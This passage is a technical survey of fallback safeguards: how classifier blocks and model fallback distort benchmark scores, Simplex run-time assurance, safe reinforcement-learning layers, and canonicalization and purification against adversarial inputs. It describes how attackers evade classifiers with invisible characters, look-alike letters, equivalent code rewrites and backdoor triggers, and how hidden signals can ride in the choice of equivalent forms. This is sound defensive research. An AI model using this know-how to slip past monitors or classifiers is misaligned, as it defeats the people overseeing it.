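In the paper, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. The other three models, including Opus 4.8, all answered the same 215 of these correctly. At most 36 of the 215 were questions Fable 5 got wrong, so it refused at least 179 of them. Opus 4.8 therefore answered between 179 and 222 of the refused questions correctly, which means its accuracy on the questions Fable 5 answered was between 93.9% and 98.0%. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on those questions, so either model could be the better one on them. If Opus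 4.8 had answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%.

The problem is worse when the first model answers few questions. On RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, the system refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. After the researchers reworded the request, it answered 104 of them, and Fable 5's first suggestion was right in 39.4%. Opus 4.8 scored 27.4% on the full set. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against concluding that Fable 5 is better, because the 104 cases are the ones the system did not refuse, rather than a random sample. The same warning applies, less strongly, to their MedQA result.

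LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, had this problem with Fable 5.1. In 10,552 runs, the system almost always refused work on pathogens but never refused questions about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. On one test, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that the model's ability was hard to compare with Opus 5's, and described examples of better reasoning instead.

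The set of untouched tasks isn't even fixed for a given model, so two testers can use the same questions and score different subsets of them. LatchBio used two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. On one test, the system refused 49.3% of the time with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Most refusals outside the biosecurity tests came after the model had started work, typically after four commands, so they depended partly on what it had read by then.

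### Which score to use

A customer who will use the fallback should look at the blended score, preferably for their own subject. A customer who won't use it needs the score that counts blocks as failures, since they would get a refusal. The score on untouched answers alone shows how reliable the first model is on work that the classifiers let through, but it doesn't measure the model's ability in the subjects they block.

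None of the three scores measures how much the safeguard reduces usefulness. To measure that, a tester has to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the classifiers, which also removes the selection bias. Anthropic could do this with the less restricted Mythos 5, but outside testers had no general access to it. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that summarised Anthropic's technical report, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Even so, Fable 5 was only slightly behind Mythos 5 on almost all the coding tests.

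Anthropic's launch table was less helpful to customers. Digital Applied reports that it showed the higher of Mythos 5's and Fable 5's scores, so the cybersecurity and biology figures were for Mythos 5. In those subjects, the Fable 5 that customers could use performed more like Opus 4.8.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and later restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which happened to let outsiders make a similar comparison. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two versions on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test with two equally weighted parts. The score for building integrations between systems fell from 61.3% to 59.3%, while the score for diagnosing faults from the records of running software fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The overall score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, which halved Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. On a test of professional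 work such as law and banking, the score hardly changed (43.6% before and 43.3% after). Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which is plausible because the fall was concentrated in debugging, and debugging can look a lot like searching for a weakness to attack.

A score for such a system therefore depends on the version of the classifiers as well as the model, and most published comparisons over time don't separate the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. This may not be an improvement on the 8% in June, which was a share of tasks, because a task in which the system switches models late counts as a whole task in the June figure but may add only a few tokens to the September one. The index had also changed. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, when the index had ten tests, and 60 in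 July, when, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it had nine.

### Harm prevented

All of these tests measure lost usefulness. They consist mostly of exam questions and professional tasks that give credit for right answers, so a block can only lower the score. A more lenient classifier could therefore raise Fable 5's scores, no matter how much danger it added.

The meaning of the fallback's success rate on diverted tasks also depends on whether the tasks are dangerous. From the GPQA figures, Opus 4.8 must have answered about 85% or more of the diverted questions correctly. Since these were harmless science questions, users lost little. If the questions had been dangerous, the same rate would mean that the replacement had prevented very little, because the weaker model could give most of the same help.

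To measure the harm prevented, a tester would need to leave the fallback on and record how far the whole system gets on tasks where success is dangerous. Anthropic left the fallback off in its cyberattack test of Fable 5, so that test doesn't measure the harm prevented. A realistic test would also need people who know about the safeguard and try to get around it, because exam questions are not written to avoid a classifier.

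## Replacing unsafe actions in robots and other controlled machines

Engineers who build aircraft and robots can sometimes prove that a fallback is safe, whereas tests can only estimate how much safer a weaker language model is as a fallback. Many of these engineers use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, according to Crenshaw (2008). A capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a monitor checks its commands. If a command could lead to danger, a simple, verified controller takes over. Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance.

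Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting example. A fast program sorts a list, but nobody has been able to verify the program. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

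The final list is correct however bad the fast program is. In the notation of the first section, the checker has *t* = 1 and the fallback has *w* = 0, so the failure rate b(1 − t) + Fw is zero for any *b*. This holds even if the fast program was written to cause harm, as long as it can't tamper with the checker or the fallback. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for.

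A monitor often can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. Under Sha's rule, the monitor accepts even a clumsy command unless the command might take the machine outside the conditions in which the simple controller can stabilise it. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the main control software is new and complex, but the aircraft should stay within the limits of a second controller based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

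### Handing over in time

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The pendulum fails if it leans more than 1 radian (57 degrees). The monitor simulates each proposed command for one step of 0.05 seconds, then simulates the backup controller for up to 100 steps. If the pendulum passes the limit anywhere in the simulation, the backup takes over immediately.

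Suppose two commands would each leave the pendulum leaning 0.8 radians and still falling outwards, one at 2 radians per second and the other at 3. According to Hamilton and colleagues' equations, the backup can stop the pendulum at 0.89 radians after the first command, but after the second the pendulum reaches 1.02 radians despite the backup. A monitor that checked only the angle after each command would allow both, and the second would make failure unavoidable.

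The result also depends on the backup, which pushes harder the further the pendulum leans. If the backup used the motor's full power from the start, it would stop the faster pendulum at 0.86 radians. A better backup therefore allows the capable controller more freedom.

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can stabilise the machine. Engineers can rarely calculate this region exactly. An estimate that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small makes the monitor hand over earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these early handovers by calculating regions for many conditions in advance. While the machine runs, the monitor uses the region that fits the current conditions, and it can choose between several verified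 controllers.

The system was tested in simulation and on a wheeled robot that had to follow a path. It stayed safe when faults were introduced and protected the robot from the mistakes of a controller that had learned by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13, which is less than 10% of the time between commands. Checks by language models can require far more computation, as in the arithmetic tests with GPT-6 Astra.

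The monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends keeping the simple controller active for a minimum time, because rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

Some systems let the capable controller try again before they use the fallback. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a design for self-driving cars, the safety layer sends the learned software a list of the limits its action would break and requests a new action. If the new action also fails the check, the safety layer uses its own verified action. An earlier version could only bring the car to a full stop. The second attempt doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the new action must pass the same check.

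### Replacement, projection and masking

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that controls a real machine could do damage while it learns, so researchers put a safety layer between the agent and the machine. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on safety layers that come with a proof of safety and sorts them into three groups.

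Suppose an agent sets a vehicle's speed between 0 and 100 km/h, only speeds up to 60 km/h are currently safe, and the agent proposes 90 km/h.

- Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. The layer can sample one at random, here any speed from 0 to 60, or use a fixed failsafe controller, which might brake to a stop.
- Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, here 60.
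- Action masking offers the agent only speeds from 0 to 60 in the first place.

With replacement, the new action depends only on the machine's state, so the rejected proposal's only effect is to trigger the replacement. A projected action still depends on the proposal. For example, if a drone's agent proposes a thrust and a turn, projection may reduce the thrust and leave the turn unchanged.

A sampled safe action also differs from a resample, because the safety layer draws it without using the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent chooses an unsafe action 50% of the time and two safe ones 30% and 20% of the time. Sampled replacement splits the unsafe 50% equally between the two safe actions, which raises them to 55% and 45%. Masking rescales the agent's own probabilities to 60% and 40%. Resampling from the agent until an action passes a perfect checker gives the same result as masking but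 can take repeated draws.

But masking requires the layer to identify which actions are safe before the agent chooses. If the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, the layer has to check every one. A failsafe controller needs to supply only one safe action, and Krasowski and colleagues note that using one may be the only practical choice when time is short.

### The drone benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite random disturbances. The drone could move up, down and sideways, and tilt. They used four learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and PPO) and ran PPO with both a continuous range of actions and a fixed list. They trained each combination ten times from different random starting points.

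No agent with a safety layer broke a safety limit. In test flights after training, the unprotected agents trained with TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96%. The table gives the average reward for these three algorithms (closer to zero is better) and the percentage of steps on which the safety layer changed the action.

| Algorithm | No safety layer | Sampled safe action | Failsafe action | Projection |
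|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Continuous PPO | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |

Projection intervened most often. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because the nearest safe action lies on the edge of the safe region and leaves few safe actions for the next step. A sampled action is usually further from the edge. Masking gave the best reward of the four methods with TD3 (−0.16) and the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). The version of masking they used for continuous actions can represent only some shapes of safe region, which may make it too cautious.

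The safety layer did not help every agent. When PPO chose from a fixed list of actions, the unprotected agent had no violations in the test flights and scored −0.11, and no protected version did better. The pendulum was also easy enough for most versions to earn similar rewards. These are small problems, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for more complex machines.

### What the agent learns from a replaced action

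After a replacement, the agent has proposed one action and the machine has carried out another. The training software can credit the result to the proposed action, with or without subtracting a penalty for the intervention, or to the action carried out.

The penalty worked best on average. With continuous PPO and sampled replacement, it improved the drone's reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut interventions from 23% of steps to 10%. Crediting the executed action lowered the reward to −0.43 and raised interventions to 86% of steps. PPO assumes that its training data come from the agent's own current choices, but this method records the layer's actions as the agent's. SAC can learn from actions the agent did not choose, and its results were almost the same with every method.

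An agent can also come to rely on the layer. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and tested them with and without it. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, agents trained using PPO with no penalty for interventions succeeded in 92% of tests with the layer on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did about as well without the layer (92%) as with it (89%). Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random starting point of its training.

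Dependence does little harm if the layer is always on and never misses an unsafe action. It would do more harm with an imperfect checker, because the failure rate includes b(1 − t), and training behind the checker could raise *b*. A developer who trains a generator this way should also test it with the checker off.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safety layer doesn't lower the reward an agent eventually reaches if the layer blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. The agent can still carry out any safe strategy, so the best strategy with the layer is as good as the best safe strategy without it. The proof doesn't cover a layer that also blocks safe actions, and such a layer might rule out the best strategy.

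Oh and colleagues tested two approximate layers on a simulated car. One layer simulated each proposed action and checked whether the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations during training in five runs on each of two tasks. The other used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a layer. With either layer, the agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of unprotected agents.

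### What the proof needs

The basic proof assumes that the machine starts in a state with at least one verified safe action. The checker approves an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe and also has a verified safe action. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the machine always has a safe action available.

For this argument, the operator needs a definition of "unsafe" that a program can check, such as a maximum angle or a minimum distance, and a model of how the machine responds to commands. The model can be simpler than reality, but it has to allow for everything that could affect safety, including disturbances such as wind. If a motor breaks and the model doesn't allow for that, the proof no longer applies.

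The checker also needs an estimate of the machine's current state with a known margin of error. In the self-driving design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner, and the guarantee covers only obstacles that are tall enough for their distance. No controller can prevent every collision that other road users cause. Krasowski and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often use a weaker definition of safety, which doesn't count unavoidable accidents caused by others.

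Even with a good model, the calculation can be too large. Oh and colleagues report that one exact method becomes impractical when more than six continuous numbers describe the machine's state. Their simulated car gives the agent more than 40 measurements, so they used approximations.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment cannot anticipate everything in an open environment. It recommends letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. A monitor would then have to check those assumptions as well as the controller's commands.

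### Why text and computer use are harder

A chatbot can already fall back on refusing to answer, which is safe in most situations, but it lacks a checker that catches every bad answer. Whether a text is harmful often depends on who reads it and what they do next, which no program can determine from the text alone. Masking whole answers is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

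An AI agent that uses a computer can affect websites, other companies' servers and people who read its emails, and nobody has modeled all their possible responses. The agent also sees only a small part of this environment. Even stopping may be unsafe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. Like the pendulum's backup controller, the weaker model that takes over from a flagged agent may be unable to undo what has already been done.

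Operators can still get guarantees for narrow rules that ordinary software can enforce. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what a patient in pain will do, but the pump must keep the patient safe however often they press the button. Similarly, an operator can limit how much money an agent may spend or which folders it may change. If the software that enforces the limit is correct and the agent can't alter it, the limit holds whatever the agent tries. But a limit on folders doesn't guarantee that the code the agent writes in a permitted folder is safe to run.

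## Standard forms for program code and text

A limit on which folders an AI agent may change works only if the software enforcing it recognises every way of writing a folder's name. The path /work/../private/keys starts with the permitted folder /work, but the two dots lead back out of it, so the path points to the same file as /private/keys. Security software therefore converts each path to a standard form before checking it against the permitted folders. This conversion is a simple case of canonicalization.

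Learned classifiers have a similar weakness. An adversary can keep rewriting a program or sentence, without changing what it does or means, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. As a defence, the developer can canonicalize every input, converting it to a standard version called the normal form, and show the classifier only that version. Because the system converts every input, no checker has to decide which ones are suspicious.

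*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rotated and stretched images, defines canonicalization as applying a function that gives the same result for every version of an input. That result must also be one of the versions.

### Normalize-and-predict

*Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to programs in a method called normalize-and-predict. The method starts from a relation, a list of changes an attacker can make, in any number and any order, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. Two programs are in the same equivalence class if these changes can turn each one into the other.

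A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if it gives the same answer for *x* and every version of it that an attacker can reach. To achieve this, the developer writes a normalizer *N* that maps every program in a class to the same member of that class, called the normal form. The developer trains the classifier only on normal forms, and the system returns f(N(x)) instead of f(x).

The proof takes one line. If *z* is another member of the same class as *x*, then N(z) = N(x), and therefore

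f(N(z)) = f(N(x))

This guarantee holds for any classifier, even against an attacker who knows exactly how the classifier and the normalizer work. But it covers only changes within a class, and the unchanged answer may still be wrong.

### A small example

Suppose that an attacker can swap two statements that don't depend on each other, and can exchange the names of two variables. These four programs then form a class, and each of them prints −2:

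1. `a = 3; b = 5; print(a - b)`
2. `b = 5; a = 3; print(a - b)`
3. `b = 3; a = 5; print(b - a)`
4. `a = 5; b = 3; print(b - a)`

The normalizer first sorts the assignments by value, then renames the variables to *a* and *b* in order of appearance. Sorting turns the fourth program into the third, and renaming turns that into the first. The other three also end up as the first program. An adversary could have encoded a two-bit message in the choice among the four versions, but normalizing removes the message.

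The order of the two steps matters. If the normalizer renames the variables before it sorts the assignments, programs 1 and 3 become program 1, and programs 2 and 4 become program 3. The attacker can still choose between two forms, and the classifier may treat them differently.

### What merging costs

A normalizer that turns every program into the same program would make any classifier perfectly robust, but also useless, because the classifier would give the same answer every time. (It would also break the second condition in Lindner and colleagues' definition.) Less extreme merging can also lose accuracy. After normalization, the classifier has to give one label to a whole class, so the best accuracy it can reach is

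Σ (largest share of all inputs that belong to class C and have the same label), summed over all classes C

A longer paper by the same team, *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), proves that adding a change to the relation cannot raise this figure. The figure falls if the change joins two groups of programs whose most common labels differ.

Suppose programs can do the same job with either of two system calls, A and B. Half use call A, and 90% of those are malicious. The other half use call B, and 20% of those are malicious. A classifier that uses only the call is right 85% of the time. If all malware authors switch to call B, its accuracy falls to 40%. A normalizer that merges the two calls removes the only information the classifier uses. The best the classifier can then do is label every program malicious, which is right 55% of the time whether or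 not the malware authors switch.

In this example, merging gives up accuracy that the classifier would have lost under attack anyway. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a classifier gives the right label to the input and to every version the attacker can reach. If the classifier with the highest robust accuracy gives different labels to two members of a class, it already counts as wrong on every member, because the attacker can get from any member to any other. Giving the whole class one of those labels therefore can't lower robust accuracy.

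The proof requires changes to be reversible. In an example from the longer paper, an attacker can turn program *x* into either *y* or *z*, which have different labels, but can't turn them back. Program *x* makes up 2% of inputs, and the other two make up 49% each. A normalizer that merges all three limits accuracy to about half. Keeping *y* and *z* apart gives 98%, because the attacker can cause mistakes only on *x*. Wang and colleagues therefore normalize reversible changes and handle one-way changes with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked examples.

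### Identifying the author of a program

Classifiers can often identify a program's author from its style, which helps investigators trace malware or plagiarism. An author who wants to stay anonymous can change the style without changing what the program does.

Wang and colleagues tested their defence on 1,632 C++ programs by 204 people, who had all solved the same eight problems in a Google programming contest. They trained on seven of the problems and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on all eight. They used an existing attack that searches combinations of 42 changes for a combination that makes the classifier misidentify the author.

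Their normalizer covers 35 of the changes. Finding the exact normal form could mean comparing an enormous number of versions, since a program with *n* replaceable calls and *k* options for each has kⁿ versions from those calls alone. The normalizer instead counts certain features, such as "for" loops and conditions that test several things at once, and makes only changes that lower the total. For example, it turns "for" loops into "while" loops but never the reverse. Each change lowers the total by at least one, so a program with a total of 30 needs at most 30 changes. The result is an approximate normal form, because two versions of a program may still end up slightly different.

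The table shows how often the classifiers identified the right author. The LSTM is a type of neural network, and the random forest combines many decision trees.

| Classifier and defence | No attack | Attack with the 35 covered changes | Attack with all 42 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no defence | 90.4% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| Random forest, normalized | 76.1% | 70.5% | 37.3% |
| LSTM, no defence | 88.4% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
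| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.7% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| LSTM, normalized | 78.7% | 71.2% | 49.9% |

In both attacks on the normalized classifiers, the attacker could run the normalizer and plan around it. A perfect normalizer would have made the 35 covered changes ineffective. The loss of 6 to 8 points probably occurred because the normal forms were approximate.

The last column shows how much protection depends on which changes the normalizer covers. The seven it doesn't cover include renaming variables and functions to imitate another programmer. Wang and colleagues left renaming out because the names also help identify the real author. Merging programs with different variable names, as in the small example above, would be harmless for a malware detector but would remove evidence of authorship here.

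When there is no attack, normalization lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points for the LSTM and 14 for the random forest. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile if a sizable share of inputs come from attackers. Their figures imply that normalization helps the LSTM once about one program in six is an attack. For the random forest, attacks must make up one program in five if the attacker uses only the changes that normalization covers, and more than one in four if the attacker uses all 42 changes.

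Adversarial training did much worse, partly because the researchers had to weaken the training attack. Even with the weakened attack, training took more than 20 days on a 72-core server, while normalizing the data took less than 12 hours. The trained classifier was about 60% accurate against the weakened attack but only 30.8% accurate against the full one. A longer training run with a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

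### Detecting malware

The second experiment used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs. The classifier's only input was which of 22,761 system calls each program used. An attacker could add calls the program didn't need or replace calls with equivalent ones.

Wang and colleagues identified nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent calls. Their normalizer replaces each group with a single entry that records whether the program uses any call in the group. An attacker can still add calls but can't simply remove one that the malware needs, so Wang and colleagues used adversarial training to defend against additions.

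| Defence | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed under attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Earlier adversarial training, additions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, additions and replacements | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalization, plus adversarial training for additions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

In the first section's notation, the attack reduces the undefended checker's *t* from about 0.94 to zero, while normalization keeps it at about 0.95. Normalization also raises *f* from 0.10 to 0.12. This drawback is much smaller than in the authorship test, probably because the choice between equivalent calls provides little information about whether a program is malicious. The attacks changed the lists of calls rather than working programs, so they avoided the practical difficulty of rewriting malware without breaking it.

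Normalization can also fail against backdoors that an attacker plants through the training data. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tests triggers that consist of ordinary code rewritten in a particular equivalent form. Converting the training examples to a required style had "very limited success" against them. A likely reason is that a style rule removes a trigger only if it covers the kind of change the trigger uses.

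*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, describes adversarial training as the main emerging defence against disguised malicious code. It also calls for provably correct code transformation tools. A normalizer needs such tools too, because one wrong rule could give a harmless program and a dangerous one the same standard form.

### Undoing changes to characters

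Some changes to text can be removed exactly by converting the text to a normal form. An attacker can insert characters that take up no space on the screen, add extra spaces, or replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A human reader hardly notices these changes, but a language model receives quite different tokens.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested how changes such as inserting invisible characters affect nine detectors of AI-generated text. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts. With the invisible characters inserted, one detector flagged 98.5% of the human texts. A simple program that removes these characters brought the rate back to 1.0% and restored 97% of the altered documents exactly.

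Replacing too many look-alike letters can alter text that was never attacked. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 look-alikes with the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 that map to basic Latin characters. The full list undid 98.0% of the attacker's substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But it altered 15% of unattacked documents, compared with 3% for the short table. For example, it can turn a look-alike capital I into a lowercase L. The full list increased false positives on unaltered human texts for four of the nine detectors, and the short table for none.

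Attackers can also switch to changes that the rules don't cover. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a rule-based normalizer, written at Meta, that removes inserted characters, look-alikes and some forms of censored spelling. On one set of hate speech tests with invisible characters, it raised the classifiers' average score by up to 49 percentage points. The researchers then asked security specialists to write 98 examples of disguised hate speech, and gave them the normalizer's code halfway through the session. On these, it raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many used misspellings or swaps such as "@" for "a", which the normalizer did not handle.

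### Rewriting text with a language model

Synonyms don't form exact classes. "Cheap" can mean "inexpensive" or "shoddy", so a normalizer that merged every pair of synonyms would put all three words in the same class, but a classifier of product reviews must distinguish "inexpensive" from "shoddy". If the rules depend on context instead, the normalizer has to interpret the sentence, which no simple program can do reliably.

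Researchers have therefore trained language models to rewrite the text. This is a kind of purification, a defense also common for images, which passes data through a generative model to remove an adversary's changes. The proof for normalize-and-predict does not apply, because a language model may rewrite two equivalent sentences differently. An attacker can look for an equivalent sentence whose rewrite still fools the classifier.

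An early example is ATINTER, a rewriter built from the language model T5 in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023). Gupta and colleagues used an attack called TextFooler to replace words in sentences with synonyms, one at a time, until a classifier made a mistake. They then trained the rewriter to recover the original sentence from the final version and from each intermediate one. The training data also included unaltered sentences, which the rewriter had to leave alone.

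In tests of ATINTER, the attack could query the rewriter and classifier together without limit. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, from 92.4% to 4.8%. With ATINTER, accuracy was 24.0% under attack and 92.0% on unaltered reviews. The defence worked better on news articles, where it raised accuracy under attack from 18.2% to 73.0%.

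Larger rewriters did better. On the film reviews, average accuracy across five attacks was about 20% with no defence, 22% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters, and 46% with one of 3 billion. A rewriter trained on film reviews also raised accuracy on news articles from 18.2% to 30.8%, but on a test of logical relations between sentences it raised accuracy only from 1.1% to 2.8%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could attack the rewriter itself. They expected this to be difficult because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores, but they did not investigate it separately.

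### Three rewrites and a vote

*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, instead of a rewriter trained against a particular attack. GPT-4o paraphrases the text, summarises it, and translates it into another language and back. The classifier labels each of the three new texts, and the system returns the majority label. In a cheaper version, three small GPT-2 models trained on 10,000 sentences imitate GPT-4o's rewrites.

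The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | ATINTER | GPT-4o rewrites | GPT-2 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 15.5% | 26.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 12.3% | 24.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| TextBugger (letters and words) | 27.4% | 41.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 4.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 74.0% |

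These gains are large, but the test was easier than Gupta and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier and then rewrote the resulting texts, so the attack never searched for wording that would survive a rewrite. An attacker who could query the whole system would probably do better.

The comparison with ATINTER may also be uneven. The paper says in one place that these results are for news articles and in another that they are for film reviews. ATINTER's scores are close to those that Gupta and colleagues measured on film reviews, in a test where the attack could also search against the rewriter. If ATINTER faced that harder attack here, part of the gap comes from the test rather than from better rewriting.

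Jiang and colleagues also used the rewrites against backdoors. They trained classifiers on data poisoned with four kinds of trigger and measured how often the classifiers mislabelled text containing the trigger. ONION, an older defence, deletes words that look out of place.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | GPT-4o rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare word "cf" | 100% | 19.5% | 12.3% |
| A fixed sentence about a 3D film | 100% | 95.3% | 13.7% |
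| Poetic style | 78.7% | 82.0% | 23.5% |
| A particular sentence structure | 87.4% | 92.8% | 43.7% |

The first two triggers have almost no effect after rewriting, since the classifier mislabels about 8% of ordinary texts anyway. The sentence-structure trigger is harder to remove, perhaps because a paraphrase or translation often keeps the order of the clauses. Another older defence, RAP, did better on that trigger, at 30.7%. But RAP reduced accuracy on ordinary texts to 68% and 51% for two of the other triggers, while the classifiers with GPT-4o rewrites stayed between 88% and 95% accurate.

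### When the classifier needs the original wording

Paraphrasing usually keeps a favourable film review favourable and a sports article about sport. But it replaces the wording, which an AI-text detector has to rely on.

Shill and Nandi tested whether paraphrasing could protect such a detector. An attacker can choose the wording of a document but not of a paraphrase the defender makes later, so the paraphrase might be harder to manipulate. They paraphrased 100 human texts, 100 machine texts, and an attacker's paraphrases of those machine texts five times each, then ran a detector on the results.

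The defence made the detector worse. Before paraphrasing, the detector scored a randomly chosen unattacked machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text 95% of the time. After paraphrasing, this fell to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. For attacked machine texts, the figure fell from 96% to 77%. The average gap between the scores of unattacked machine texts and human texts shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, because the detector was now largely measuring the style of the model that had written all the paraphrases.

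## Cleaning images by adding noise and regenerating them

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In a common test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People hardly notice changes of this size, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *ADBM* that they cut a classifier's accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from 97% to zero.

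Nobody can write rules that convert every slightly altered photograph of a cat to one standard form, so researchers purify images with generative models instead. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known method, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. DiffPure works as follows:

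1. The system mixes the image *x* with random noise: x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) ε. Here ε is a separate random number for each colour value, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh randomness along the way.
3. The classifier labels the regenerated image.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues ran about 10% of the full noising process, which gives an α of about 0.90. The added noise is typically about 40 on the 0–255 scale, five times the attacker's limit. The system purifies every image, and the classifier needs no retraining.

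### A new draw that depends on the input

In the ideal case, the chance that the diffusion model regenerates a particular image x₀ follows from Bayes' rule, as Li and colleagues show. It is proportional to

p(x₀) × exp(−‖x_t − √α x₀‖² / (2(1 − α)))

The first factor is how common x₀ is among clean images, and the second is how well x₀ fits the noisy image. With almost no noise, only the image the system received fits, so the model returns it with any adversarial change still in place. With extreme noise, every image fits about equally well, and the model generates an image unrelated to the input. At the noise levels used for purification, the output is a new random draw, like a resample, but it stays close to the input. The adversarial change tends to disappear because clean images rarely contain anything like it.

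Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how closely purification resembles canonicalization by purifying many slightly altered versions of the same image. When the purifier used the same random numbers each time, the versions' typical distance from their common centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. When it used new random numbers each time, the distance rose to 3.28. Purification is therefore an approximate canonicalization only when the random numbers are fixed, since new ones produce different outputs even from identical inputs.

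Purification doesn't restore the original image, either. In the same study, it increased the distance between attacked images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64. Nie and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper limit on this distance, and that limit is never smaller than the attacker's change, although they had described the method as recovering clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purification usually weakens or redirects a change instead of reversing it.

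### How much noise to add

A simplified case shows why the noise level matters. Suppose that one feature of clean images follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and that the diffusion model has learned this distribution exactly. If an attacker shifts the feature, the average share of the shift that remains after purification is

αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

Purification also shrinks the image's real content by the same formula. If the feature is unusually high in this picture, the purified version keeps that share of its difference from the average.

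| Noise level | Feature that hardly varies in clean images (s = 0.05) | Feature that varies widely (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
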